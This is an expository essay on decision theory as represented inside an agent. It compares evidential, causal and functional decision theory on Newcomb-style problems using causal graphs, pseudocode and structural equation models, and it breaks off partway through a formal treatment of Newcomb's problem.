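# Representing Decision Theories Inside an Agent's Internal State

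## Decision theories and the inside of an agent

A decision theory is a rule that picks the right option for an agent, given what the agent believes, wants and can do. The rule represents beliefs as probabilities and wants as utilities, which are numbers for how good the agent considers each outcome. The main competing theories all choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

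Philosophers and economists mostly apply decision theories from the outside, to judge or explain a choice. But a decision theory can also be inside an agent, as part of what produces its choices, and the agent may be able to look it up, compare it with rivals and replace it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. The system's contents can therefore affect how others treat it as well as what it does.

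### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor is a party that forecasts the agent's choice and treats the agent according to that forecast. Here, the predictor has already examined the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

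| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that utility simply tracks dollars. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. In other words, the agent treats each act as a piece of news and asks how likely each outcome would be in the light of that news. News of one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the million is there:

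- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. (Readers who check this against Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, will find $999,000 for one-boxing at one point. That is a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what the act causes. The predictor has made its forecast and left, so nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. Call the probability that the box is full *p*. It is the same whichever act the agent considers:

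- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = $1,000,000*p* + $1,000

Two-boxing is exactly $1,000 better for every value of *p*, so the agent does not need to know *p* to reach the answer. An EDT agent maximises E[U | A = a], the expected utility given that the act is a. A CDT agent maximises E[U | do(A = a)], where "do" is Judea Pearl's operator for setting a variable by intervention. Setting the act this way affects only what is causally downstream of it.

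The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these sums of money EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes predictors that would work from ordinary statistical patterns using present-day technology, and argues that two-boxing is plainly right against them. In his view, near-perfect prediction is different because it would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, he argues, participants could not then tell whether they were the person or the simulation, so even CDT would favour one-boxing.

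Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. One-boxers end up rich, and causal theorists have to reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that reply and propose functional decision theory (FDT), which also favours one-boxing. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

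The figure of $990,000 also depends on how much the agent knows about itself. The forecast and the choice have a common cause in the agent's earlier state. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who already knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, because the act is only a sign of things it knows directly. The probability of a full box is then the same for both acts, and EDT favours two-boxing as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main replies are that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that an agent might know its beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that turns them into a choice. Neal rules out Eells's argument by stipulating that nothing the participant knows, including private facts about how the deliberation is going, may change the predictor's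 accuracy given the act. This is a reasonable way to define the problem, but it substantially restricts what the agent can know about its own workings.

EDT's choice can also depend on the agent's probabilities for its own acts. The agent cannot condition on an act to which it gives probability zero, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's version it ignores such acts. An EDT agent certain that it will two-box therefore two-boxes, whatever the boxes hold. CDT's comparison of the acts does not depend on these probabilities in this problem.

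### A model of the agent

To say where a decision theory might be located in an agent, we need an account of the agent's parts. *Agent*, an online description of the structure that agents share, gives a useful list of five: a boundary between the agent and its environment, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that chooses acts based on the values and the model. "Subjective model" is a better name for the world model here, because it is the agent's own stored picture of how outcomes depend on its acts and on other facts, and that picture can be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent that is playing chess but whose model represents the game as checkers.

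An agent in the relevant sense can push the world towards states that rank high by its values in many different environments. Acts that succeed in one environment will backfire in another, so an agent that succeeds reliably must be using its inputs to work out which environment it is in. Whatever does this is a model of some kind, which is the reason for including one.

In Newcomb's problem, the boxes and the predictor are outside the agent's boundary. The inputs are the sight of the boxes and the explanation of the rules. The subjective model includes the predictor's 99% accuracy and, for a CDT agent, the fact that the prediction came before the choice. The values rank sums of money, and the output is reaching for one box or two. When a CDT agent imagines setting its act to "one box", it changes a variable in its model to see what follows, and nothing happens to the real boxes until the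 agent moves.

The internal state is everything stored inside the agent that can affect what it does next. Write s for the internal state, o for an observation and a for an act, with subscripts for time. The agent then runs through a loop of two steps:

- s<sub>t</sub> = update(s<sub>t−1</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>)
- a<sub>t</sub> = choose(s<sub>t</sub>)

An agent's update function combines an observation with the old internal state to give a new one, and its choose function maps the new state to an act. The act changes the environment, the environment supplies the next observation, and the loop repeats. For a fixed starting state, the two functions together define a policy, a mapping from each possible observation to an act. A policy contains much less information than the loop behind it, since very different pairs of update and choose functions can produce the same policy.

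### Describing, running and storing a theory

People often say that an agent "has" or "follows" a decision theory. This can mean that the theory describes the agent's behaviour, that a built-in procedure carries out the theory, or that the agent stores the theory as something it can read and change.

The weakest claim is that a decision theory describes an agent's preferences, and much of decision theory requires nothing stronger. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, then there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent's preferences are *as if* it maximised expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which such a description fits a person's bets but not their beliefs. Someone confused about bets on a coin may bet as if heads had a probability of 60%, even though the evidence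 of past tosses has led them to give it 40%.

Three simple agents that all two-box illustrate the differences. One is a lookup table. Its only relevant row maps the sight of a clear box containing $1,000 beside an opaque box to the response "take both". The table contains no probabilities, utilities or model of the predictor. An observer could equally well describe it as a causal decision theorist or as a device that takes any money it can see.

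Another is a fixed CDT calculator. It holds a subjective model and uses the steps that Yudkowsky and Soares set out for following a decision theory. For each available act, it builds a hypothetical, a temporary picture of how things would be if it took that act. It calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and performs the act with the highest figure. It is a *CDT* calculator because it builds the hypotheticals by intervention rather than by conditioning. Its designer hard-coded this method into the choose function.

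The remaining agent is an interpreter. Its internal state has separate places for a subjective model M, utilities U and the name of a decision theory D, currently "CDT". To choose, the program looks up the routine with that name and applies it to the model and utilities, so its choose function amounts to apply(D, M, U). *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes the same separation in its equations, with one variable for the theory and another for the subjective model.

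In the original problem, nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them, which is one reason it is hard to infer a procedure from behaviour. It helps to change the problem so that the predictor first observes the choice, with 99% accuracy, and then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The choice now causally affects the contents, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If their models include this change, the calculator and the interpreter both switch to one box. The lookup table still takes two because its input is the same.

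If we restore the original problem and overwrite "CDT" with "EDT" in the interpreter's memory, the interpreter one-boxes, even though its model of the boxes, its utilities and the rest of its program are unchanged. The calculator has no equivalent entry to edit, so someone would have to rewrite its choose function to get the same result. The slot that holds the theory's name is part of the interpreter's internal state, so the interpreter's update function may also be able to write to it. An observation today could then change the theory the interpreter uses tomorrow.

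On any ordinary computer, the calculator's program is also stored in memory and affects what the machine does next, so by the definition above it belongs to the internal state. The contrast between the agents therefore cannot rest only on whether the theory is somewhere in the internal state. An explicit representation of a decision theory is a stored item that encodes the theory, affects the agent's choices, and can be read or changed separately from the rest of the agent. A decision theory textbook saved on the calculator's disk encodes CDT but does not affect its choices. The calculator's code does affect them, but the theory is mixed in with everything else the code does, so its representation of CDT is implicit.

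However, separateness is a matter of degree. A calculator whose programmer had put the intervention step in one well-labelled subroutine would be close to being an interpreter. *Agent* likewise doesn't require its five parts to be sharply distinct, since a world model may be mixed up with the planning that uses it. The interpreter is also only partly explicit, because the routine that reads the slot and applies its contents is as fixed as anything in the calculator.

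### Criterion and procedure

A criterion of right choice is a condition that an option must meet to be right. Under CDT, read as a criterion, an option is right if no alternative has a higher expected utility, counting only what the options cause. This doesn't specify how to find such an option. A decision procedure is the computation an agent runs to make a choice. Ethicists have long drawn a similar distinction. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare and still advise people not to calculate welfare constantly.

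The difference is often hard to see in the formulas, because the same formula can express both. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the equation for EDT can be read as a constraint on the probabilities an agent assigns to hypothetical outcomes, as advice about what information to keep and how to build hypotheticals from it, or as an algorithm that a programmer could put into a machine. Of these three readings, only the algorithm has to correspond to steps inside the agent.

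An agent can therefore meet a criterion without storing it. In the original Newcomb's problem, the lookup table takes the act that CDT's criterion picks out given an accurate model and money as the utility, though nothing in the table encodes CDT. The model and utility have to be specified because the criterion refers to an agent's beliefs and utilities, and a table has neither. The table's designer may have calculated the answer once and written it down, or the row may be correct by luck. Conversely, a calculator running a CDT procedure may miss the option the criterion favours if it makes an arithmetical slip or runs out of time before valuing every option.

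This is a realistic possibility for agents with limited time and memory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that maximising over all possible actions would be intractable with a realistic model, which would contain a variable for every belief. A limited agent therefore has to rely on shortcuts. If the shortcuts are good, the agent may make the same choices as the full calculation would in the cases it meets, without containing a copy of the theory.

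One can also accept a criterion and recommend against running the matching procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a position on Newcomb's problem, in which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, even though one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory and would reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a criterion can be correct if, by its own standard, agents should not use it to decide, and calculating the payoffs cannot settle that question.

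The arithmetic does affect which theory a designer should build into an agent. Suppose a designer who accepts CDT must fill the interpreter's slot before the predictor examines it, and the predictor is 99% accurate whichever theory the slot contains. The entry then helps cause the forecast. The expected payoff is $990,000 for an interpreter that will one-box and $11,000 for one that will two-box. These match EDT's figures for the two acts, but here they are the causal expected utilities of two designs, so by CDT's own standard the designer should write "EDT" in the slot.

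## What has to be stored

The interpreter in the previous section kept the name of a theory in its slot and had a fixed routine for each name. What else such an agent must store depends on each routine's inputs and output. Erik Jenner asked what these would be if a decision theory is a function, in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong titled *What is a decision theory as a mathematical object*.

Jenner knew of only one approach, which he took from Yudkowsky and Soares. The function takes a state and an act, and returns a probability distribution over how the world would turn out if the agent took that act in that state. On this view, a decision theory is a way of building hypotheticals, and EDT and FDT share the CDT calculator's other steps.

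If that is right, an agent that switches theories has to swap only a small part of its program. The trouble is with the inputs, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas need different ones:

- EDT(P, x) takes a probability distribution P and the observations x.
- CDT(P, G, x) also takes a graph G of which variables cause which.
- FDT(P, G, x) takes a graph that covers logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation.

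Each formula returns an act. Jenner points out that a single definition will work only if some kind of structure is rich enough for every theory, including those nobody has thought of yet. One person who replied to his question called a good general definition a big open problem. Charlie Steiner suggested leaving out the models and treating a decision theory as something that takes in a sequence of bits and outputs bits that happen to control actions. This definition is general, but it applies equally to the lookup table and the interpreter. Jenner's narrower definition is more useful for an agent meant to compare theories, and the agent must then supply the inputs each theory needs.

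### Acts, policies and theories

An agent could store much less than a theory. The Transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, shows what it would lose. Both boxes are now clear. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Its predictions are again right 99% of the time.

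The agent's policy needs an entry for a full box and an entry for an empty one, so there are four possible policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

An agent that stores only the act "one-box" gets $990,000 on average and leaves the $1,000 behind even when the other box is empty. An agent that stores the best policy takes the $1,000 in that case, but this adds only $10 on average because the agent rarely sees an empty box.

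Now suppose the agent learns that a coin toss has replaced the predictor, so the box is full half the time whatever the agent's policy. The policy in the top row now earns $500,500 on average, and always two-boxing earns $501,000. Like the lookup table in the previous section, a stored act or policy contains no probability that the agent could update, whereas an agent with a theory and a subjective model can change one probability and recalculate.

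A designer could add rows to the policy for news about the predictor. But each additional yes-or-no observation doubles the table, so twenty observations require more than a million rows, and the designer has to anticipate every observation. A stored theory replaces the table with a calculation, but the agent then has to keep a model and spend time using it, and errors in the model will lead to bad decisions.

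### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories by drawing every decision problem as the same type of graph, which they build in three stages. They write D for the act and D̃ for the rule behind it. Here, A is the act and R is the rule, because D already stands for the stored theory.

The representation starts with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it (its parents). For Newcomb's problem, the variables are the act A, the forecast F and the utility U. An arrow from A to F represents their correlation. It can't represent causation, because the act comes after the forecast.

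In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow has to stand for a direct causal influence. The arrow from A to F therefore has to be replaced with a common cause, the agent's predisposition, which has arrows to both. The network can now represent interventions, each of which replaces one variable's probability distribution and leaves the others unchanged.

The last stage makes the predisposition more precise. MacDermott and colleagues divide the variables into object-level variables, such as the act and the forecast, and mechanism variables, which determine how the object-level variables behave. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable as a parent, and the value of the mechanism fixes how the object-level variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism behind the act is the decision rule R. Because the predictor studies the agent, the mechanism behind the forecast depends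 on R:

```
decision rule R → act A → utility U
decision rule R → forecasting mechanism → forecast F → utility U
```

In Transparent Newcomb there is also an arrow from F to A, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting. A possible value of R is "one-box if full, two-box if empty", whereas A is the action the agent takes after seeing whether the box is full. Because the agent makes only one decision here, its decision rule is its whole policy.

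Separating R from A also removes a defect in some versions of Transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing, without specifying what the agent will have seen. An agent with the rule "one-box if and only if the million is missing" then makes every forecast wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about it. In a graph, this creates a loop because the forecast depends on the act, which depends on the forecast. The loop could be avoided by banning such rules, but MacDermott and colleagues instead require accurate forecasts to depend on the rule. Forecasting what the agent would do upon seeing a full box then means forecasting one entry in its rule.

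### What each theory calculates

With O for the agent's observation, the theories differ in what they hold fixed when they calculate expected utility:

- EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)], where the graph includes logical dependence

In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant. An EDT agent that conditions on one-boxing learns about its rule R, and through R about the forecast. A CDT agent sets its act A with the do-operator, which cuts the arrow from R to A, so the act is no longer evidence about anything upstream. An FDT agent sets R itself, and both the act and the forecast are downstream of R.

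In Transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent facing a full box conditions on the full box as well as on its act. The act then gives it no further information about the forecast, so the agent compares $1,001,000 for two-boxing with $1,000,000 for one-boxing. A CDT agent makes the same comparison. An FDT agent doesn't condition on what it sees, so it still compares policies, and it one-boxes, leaving the visible $1,000.

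Many philosophers find this absurd. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, argues that two-boxing is rational here because it guarantees an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the kind of agent that takes the extra $1,000 will find an empty box 99 times out of 100. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in this problem, which is odd if information is supposed to help a rational agent.

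Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of FDT differs slightly from the formula above. Their agent's model contains a variable for the output of the FDT function when its inputs are that same model and the current observation. The agent imagines setting this variable to each act in turn and chooses the act with the best result. The model can contain a variable that refers to the model itself, despite the apparent circularity, because the agent can have a variable for the output of a calculation without knowing its value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

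An FDT agent of this kind responds to an observation by changing which variable it intervenes on. When it sees a full box, it intervenes on its output for "full" and leaves its output for "empty" uncertain. Let q be its probability that it would two-box if it saw an empty box. Setting the output for "full" to one-boxing is worth $990,000 + $10q, and setting it to two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q, so one-boxing is better for every q.

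Choosing one entry of a rule and choosing the whole rule lead to the same act here, but not always. riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019) cites a problem in which two copies of an agent receive different numbers and need to give different answers. If each copy chooses only its own entry, both may answer "A", whereas if each chooses a whole rule, they can settle on one that gives "A" for one number and "B" for the other. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer choosing whole rules, although they use the simpler version in their paper.

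### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues' formula for FDT differs from CDT in two independent ways, one of which is that it is updateless. The agent chooses a rule R instead of an action A, and it doesn't condition on its observation. It has to do both, because if it conditions on the full box and then chooses a rule, the million is already certain and the best rule is one that two-boxes.

The other difference is the kind of causation in the graph, which we can see in another problem, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent and an opponent with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent knows that its twin has the same policy, but it can find out what the policy does only by deciding.

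The effect of changing the agent's rule depends on where we intervene. If we intervene on the physical program running in the agent, the twin's program stays the same, and defecting earns an extra $1 whatever the twin does. If we instead imagine the shared source code compiling differently wherever it is compiled, the twin's rule changes too. The agent then compares $2 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call the model for the second kind of intervention "logical-causal" because the intervention is on an abstract fact about what the code does.

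Combining these distinctions gives six theories. In this table, "updateful" means that the agent chooses an act and conditions on its observation.

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | E[U \| A, O] | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | E[U \| do(A), O], causal graph | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
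| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(A), O], logical-causal graph | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| R] | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(R)], causal graph | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT (updateless) | E[U \| do(R)], logical-causal graph | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT shows why the two ingredients are worth separating. It matches FDT in both of Newcomb's problems but defects against the twin, so FDT's verdict in Transparent Newcomb does not depend on the logical notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues believe that updateful FDT is new. They describe it only informally, saying that the arrow between R and A has to be reversed so that choosing an act logically affects the rule.

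EDT and updateful FDT have identical rows, as do updateless EDT and FDT, so these three problems don't distinguish all six theories. Another problem, XOR Blackmail, separates EDT from updateful FDT. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. It sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. An updateful FDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

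Updateless EDT also refuses to pay. Suppose the agent gives termites a 10% chance before any letter arrives. A policy of paying then has an expected cost of $100,900, compared with $100,000 for a policy of refusing. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers consider questionably well-defined. Substituting it would affect what an agent has to store, because updateless EDT needs no graph of causes or logical facts.

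### The models behind the theories

EDT needs only a model of associations. An agent could build one by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they saw, what they did and how well they fared. Updateless EDT needs associations between outcomes and whole rules, which specify an action for each possible observation. These rules are harder to observe. An agent that sees someone take both boxes when one is empty doesn't learn what that person would have done if it had been full.

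A CDT agent needs to know the effects of interventions. In principle, it could learn them from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents, as long as the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. If the predictor could foresee them, it would fill the boxes to match, and the results would mix the effect of the act with the effect of the prediction. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would randomly assign decision rules instead of acts.

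FDT requires an agent to represent what would change if a logical fact were different, and nobody knows how it could learn this from data. No experimenter can make a function have a different output from the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares can supply the graph by hand for a simple problem, but they consider finding a general way to learn it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

The smoking lesion problem shows that EDT and CDT models don't record which variables depend on the agent's decision function. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. With the right numbers, the probabilities match those in Newcomb's problem, with cancer in place of the forecast. EDT and CDT agents can therefore reuse their models from Newcomb's problem by renaming the variables. An FDT agent can't, because the predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision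 function and the cancer doesn't. The logical graphs therefore differ even though the probabilities and causal graphs match.

Imperfect copies are even harder to handle. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs a notion of similarity between functions. If a predictor runs a decent approximation of an agent's algorithm, its output should change when the agent's does, but there is no full theory of how closely the two algorithms have to match.

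*Operationalizing FDT*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, tries to supply some of what is missing. It proposes deriving the logical graph from conditional independence, as statisticians derive causal graphs from data. The agent would check which logical facts still carry information about which others once it knows the rest. For this, it needs probabilities for facts that it hasn't yet worked out. If it already knows them, it must be able to forget them or return to an earlier state, which an ordinary world model may not allow. The proposal still relies on intuition at one step, so a programmer couldn't yet write it down in full.

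Others doubt that the extra structure is needed. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should equal its expectations conditional on taking that action. Otherwise, a bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose money. EDT's model of associations would then be enough for any agent. But the post also concedes that EDT agents do silly things in the Troll Bridge problem, and it presents its view as work in progress.

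### Storing enough to switch

An agent that can switch among these theories needs a model rich enough for the most demanding of them. EDT can use a causal model by ignoring the directions of the arrows, and both EDT and CDT can use a model that includes the decision rule. But a more demanding theory can't use a model that stores only what a less demanding one needs. Overwriting "CDT" with "EDT" in the interpreter's slot was easy because the interpreter's model already contained everything EDT uses. If the model had stored only associations, writing "CDT" in the slot would have left the do-operator with no causal arrows to act on.

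The model also needs separate causal and logical arrows. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal graph has arrows from the shared source code to both the agent's rule and its twin's, while the logical graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's. Both graphs can use the same variables, but the agent has to record which arrows belong to which theory.

To run an updateless theory, an agent has to store the probabilities it had before an observation and keep the observation separately. Many agents instead condition on the observation and overwrite the old probabilities. After seeing a full box, such an agent gives probability 1 to "full" and has no record of how likely this was under each policy. It can still run EDT or CDT, but not an updateless theory.

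A short program illustrates these points for Transparent Newcomb. The model M is the same for both settings of D.

```
M.chance_full(rule):
    0.99 if rule[full] = one-box, otherwise 0.01

M.payoff(box, act):
    (1,000,000 if box = full, otherwise 0)
    + (1,000 if act = two-box, otherwise 0)

choose(D, M, seen):
    if D = "CDT":
        return the act with the highest M.payoff(seen, act)
    if D = "FDT":
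        for each rule r:
            c = M.chance_full(r)
            value[r] = c × M.payoff(full, r[full])
                     + (1 − c) × M.payoff(empty, r[empty])
        best = the rule with the highest value
        return best[seen]
```

When D is set to "CDT" and the program sees a full box, it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. When D is set to "FDT", it evaluates the four policies from the earlier table, picks the one worth $990,010, looks up that policy's entry for a full box and takes one box. If the box is empty, the program takes both under either setting. Against a predictor that takes the setting into account, the program averages $11,000 as a CDT agent and $990,010 as an FDT agent.

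The CDT branch never uses chance_full. A programmer who was sure the slot would always contain "CDT" could delete that function without affecting this choice, but the program would then fail if someone changed the entry to "FDT". The function is also the part the programmer had to write by hand. This was easy because the causal and logical graphs agree in Transparent Newcomb, so the FDT branch could equally be labeled "updateless CDT". To play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma under both theories, the program would need a separate graph for each.

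Many ordinary problems don't require all this storage. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT, CDT and FDT make the same choice whenever the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes. An agent that never meets a predictor or a copy of itself could probably manage with the simplest model.

### Theories of action, policy and agent design

*Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, another post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the usual debate mixes up different questions. An action theory evaluates particular acts and treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the universe. CDT and most of reinforcement learning are action theories. A policy theory looks for the best policy when other parties may know what the policy is and respond to it, as the predictor does. FDT and some versions of EDT are policy theories. An agent theory looks for the best agent to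 build out of physical parts. One example is Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which looks for the best program to run on a particular machine.

The post ranks these by how much they simplify, with agent theory the most realistic and the hardest. It says that asking whether CDT or EDT is better looks silly, because the two make different simplifying assumptions. Action theory has produced many useful algorithms, but the author knows of no industrial application of policy theory. The post recommends starting with action theory when building an AI system and correcting for its flaws as needed.

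The post's ladder does not neatly match MacDermott and colleagues' six theories. In their scheme, evidential, causal and functional reasoning can each be used to choose either an act or a rule, so CDT isn't tied to action theory. The ladder is more useful as a list of what might affect the environment: the agent's acts alone, its policy as well, or anything about how it is built. The post's objection to policy theory is that it is unclear why the environment should be able to see an agent's policy but not its program.

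None of the six formulas covers an environment that can see the agent's program. They evaluate acts and rules, so they treat two agents with the same rule as equivalent, even if one is a lookup table and the other an interpreter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to describing agents that are part of their environment, says that such an agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change, and that it isn't given a function from its choices to their results. A predictor that rewarded agents for having "FDT" in a slot, whatever they did, would be responding to something R leaves out. To represent this, a model needs a variable for the decision theory itself, like the one in Sjölander's equations.

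## The stored theory as a cause of the choice

Sjölander treats the theory an agent follows as a variable in a structural equation model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its causes.

His running example is the smoking lesion problem from the previous section, except that smoking itself may also cause cancer in some people. The equations are:

```
lesion:            G := f_G(ε_G)
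theory:            D := f_D(ε_D)
subjective model:  M := f_M(D, ε_M)
smoking:           A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)
cancer:            C := f_C(G, A, ε_C)
utility:           U := f_U(A, C, ε_U)
```

The sign ":=" assigns a value, so the variables on the right of it cause the one on the left. The functions can take any form. Each ε stands for everything else that affects a variable, such as the parents' genes in the case of the lesion. Once every ε has a value, the equations determine all the other variables. Sjölander therefore treats an agent as one set of values for all the ε terms, and a population as a probability distribution over such sets.

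We intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a constant. U(a) is the utility an agent would get if something set its act to a, and E(U(a)) is the average of U(a) over the population. This average can differ from E(U | A = a), the average utility of the agents who choose a, because those agents may differ from the rest of the population in other ways that affect utility.

In the definitions below, "argmax" picks the act a with the highest value, and "; m" marks an expectation that the agent calculates from its subjective model m:

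- EDT: if D = EDT and M = m, then A := argmax E(U | A = a; m)
- CDT: if D = CDT and M = m, then A := argmax E(U(a); m)
- Personal decision theory (PDT): if D = PDT and M = m, then A := argmax E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

EDT and CDT use population averages here. Under PDT, Sjölander's own proposal, the agent maximises the utility it expects for itself, with its particular ε. For a single agent, correct causal and evidential expectations agree, because the agent gets the same utility from an act whether the act is chosen or imposed.

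D and M together determine what an EDT or CDT agent does, so the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory. A PDT agent's act also depends on its own ε. D has an arrow to M because an agent's theory may affect which parts of its model it works out carefully.

The interpreter's slot from the first section is a physical version of D, and overwriting "CDT" with "EDT" intervenes on it. Sjölander compares D with MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule and with a node labelled FDT(P, G) in Levinstein and Soares's graphs. The decision rule has the same value for any two agents that would behave alike in every case. The FDT(P, G) node is the output of the FDT algorithm for an agent with probabilities P and graph G, so its values are acts. It belongs to the agent's own model, where the agent imagines the algorithm giving a different output. D has whole theories as its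 values and belongs to a model of the world, where an outsider can set it.

### Scoring a theory

E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)) compare acts, and judging theories by either one favours the theory that maximises it. As a common score for theories, Sjölander uses E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if everyone's theory were set to d. A policy-maker would want this figure when deciding which theory to promote through education or regulation.

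His results need two assumptions:

- *Correct models.* An agent's model is right about the expectation that its own theory uses. An EDT agent can still be wrong about causal effects. A PDT agent has to know exactly what utility it would get from each act.
- *No direct effect.* The theory affects utility only through the act, so U(a, d) = U(a). This would fail if, for example, following CDT made people unhappily introspective.

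Three theorems follow:

1. With correct models, all agents choose the same act if their theory is EDT, and all choose the same act if it is CDT.
2. With both assumptions, E(U(CDT)) ≥ E(U(d)) for every theory d that makes everyone choose the same act. CDT therefore scores at least as well as EDT.
3. With both assumptions, E(U(PDT)) ≥ E(U(d)) for every theory d.

The proofs are short. Theorem 1 holds because agents who maximise the same population average get the same answer. If the theory has no direct effect, a theory that makes everyone do act a scores E(U(a)), and CDT picks the act that maximises this score. Under PDT, each agent gets the act that is best for that agent, so no other assignment of acts to agents can have a higher average.

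Suppose utility is either 0 or 1. Smoking gives 60% of people a utility of 1 and abstaining gives them 0, while for the other 40% it is the reverse. With CDT everyone smokes, and the average utility is 0.6. With EDT everyone abstains if existing smokers fare worse than non-smokers because of the lesion, and the average is 0.4. Otherwise everyone smokes, and it is 0.6. With PDT each person does what suits them, and the average is 1.

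PDT gets its perfect score because the assumption of correct models is extremely generous to it, requiring each agent to know whether it is one of the 60% or one of the 40%. If agents knew only the percentages, a PDT agent would smoke like everyone else and the score would be 0.6. If they had a test that was right 80% of the time, they would follow it and score 0.8. But a CDT agent with the same test would do the same under the previous section's formula, in which CDT conditions on what the agent observes. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT as concerning the individual. Theorem 3 seems to show the value of self-knowledge more than a new way of choosing.

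A model for EDT can be correct only about the population as it was before the intervention. If everyone's theory is EDT, everyone chooses the same act, so there is no average for the other act. Sjölander notices a related "touch of circularity", since conditioning on an act seems to presuppose that the agent has already chosen. He answers that the model exists before the act and helps cause it.

### Newcomb's problem in the model

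For Newcomb's problem, let A be the choice and F the forecast, each equal to 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. The small sum is x = $1,000 and the large sum is z = $1,000,000. G now stands for everything the predictor uses apart from the theory, such as age, sex and education.

```
other traits:      G := f_G(ε_G)
theory:            D := f_D(G, ε_D)
subjective model:  M := f_M(G, D, ε_M)
forecast:          F := f_F(G, D, ε_F)
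act:               A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)
money:             U := xA + z(1 − F)
```

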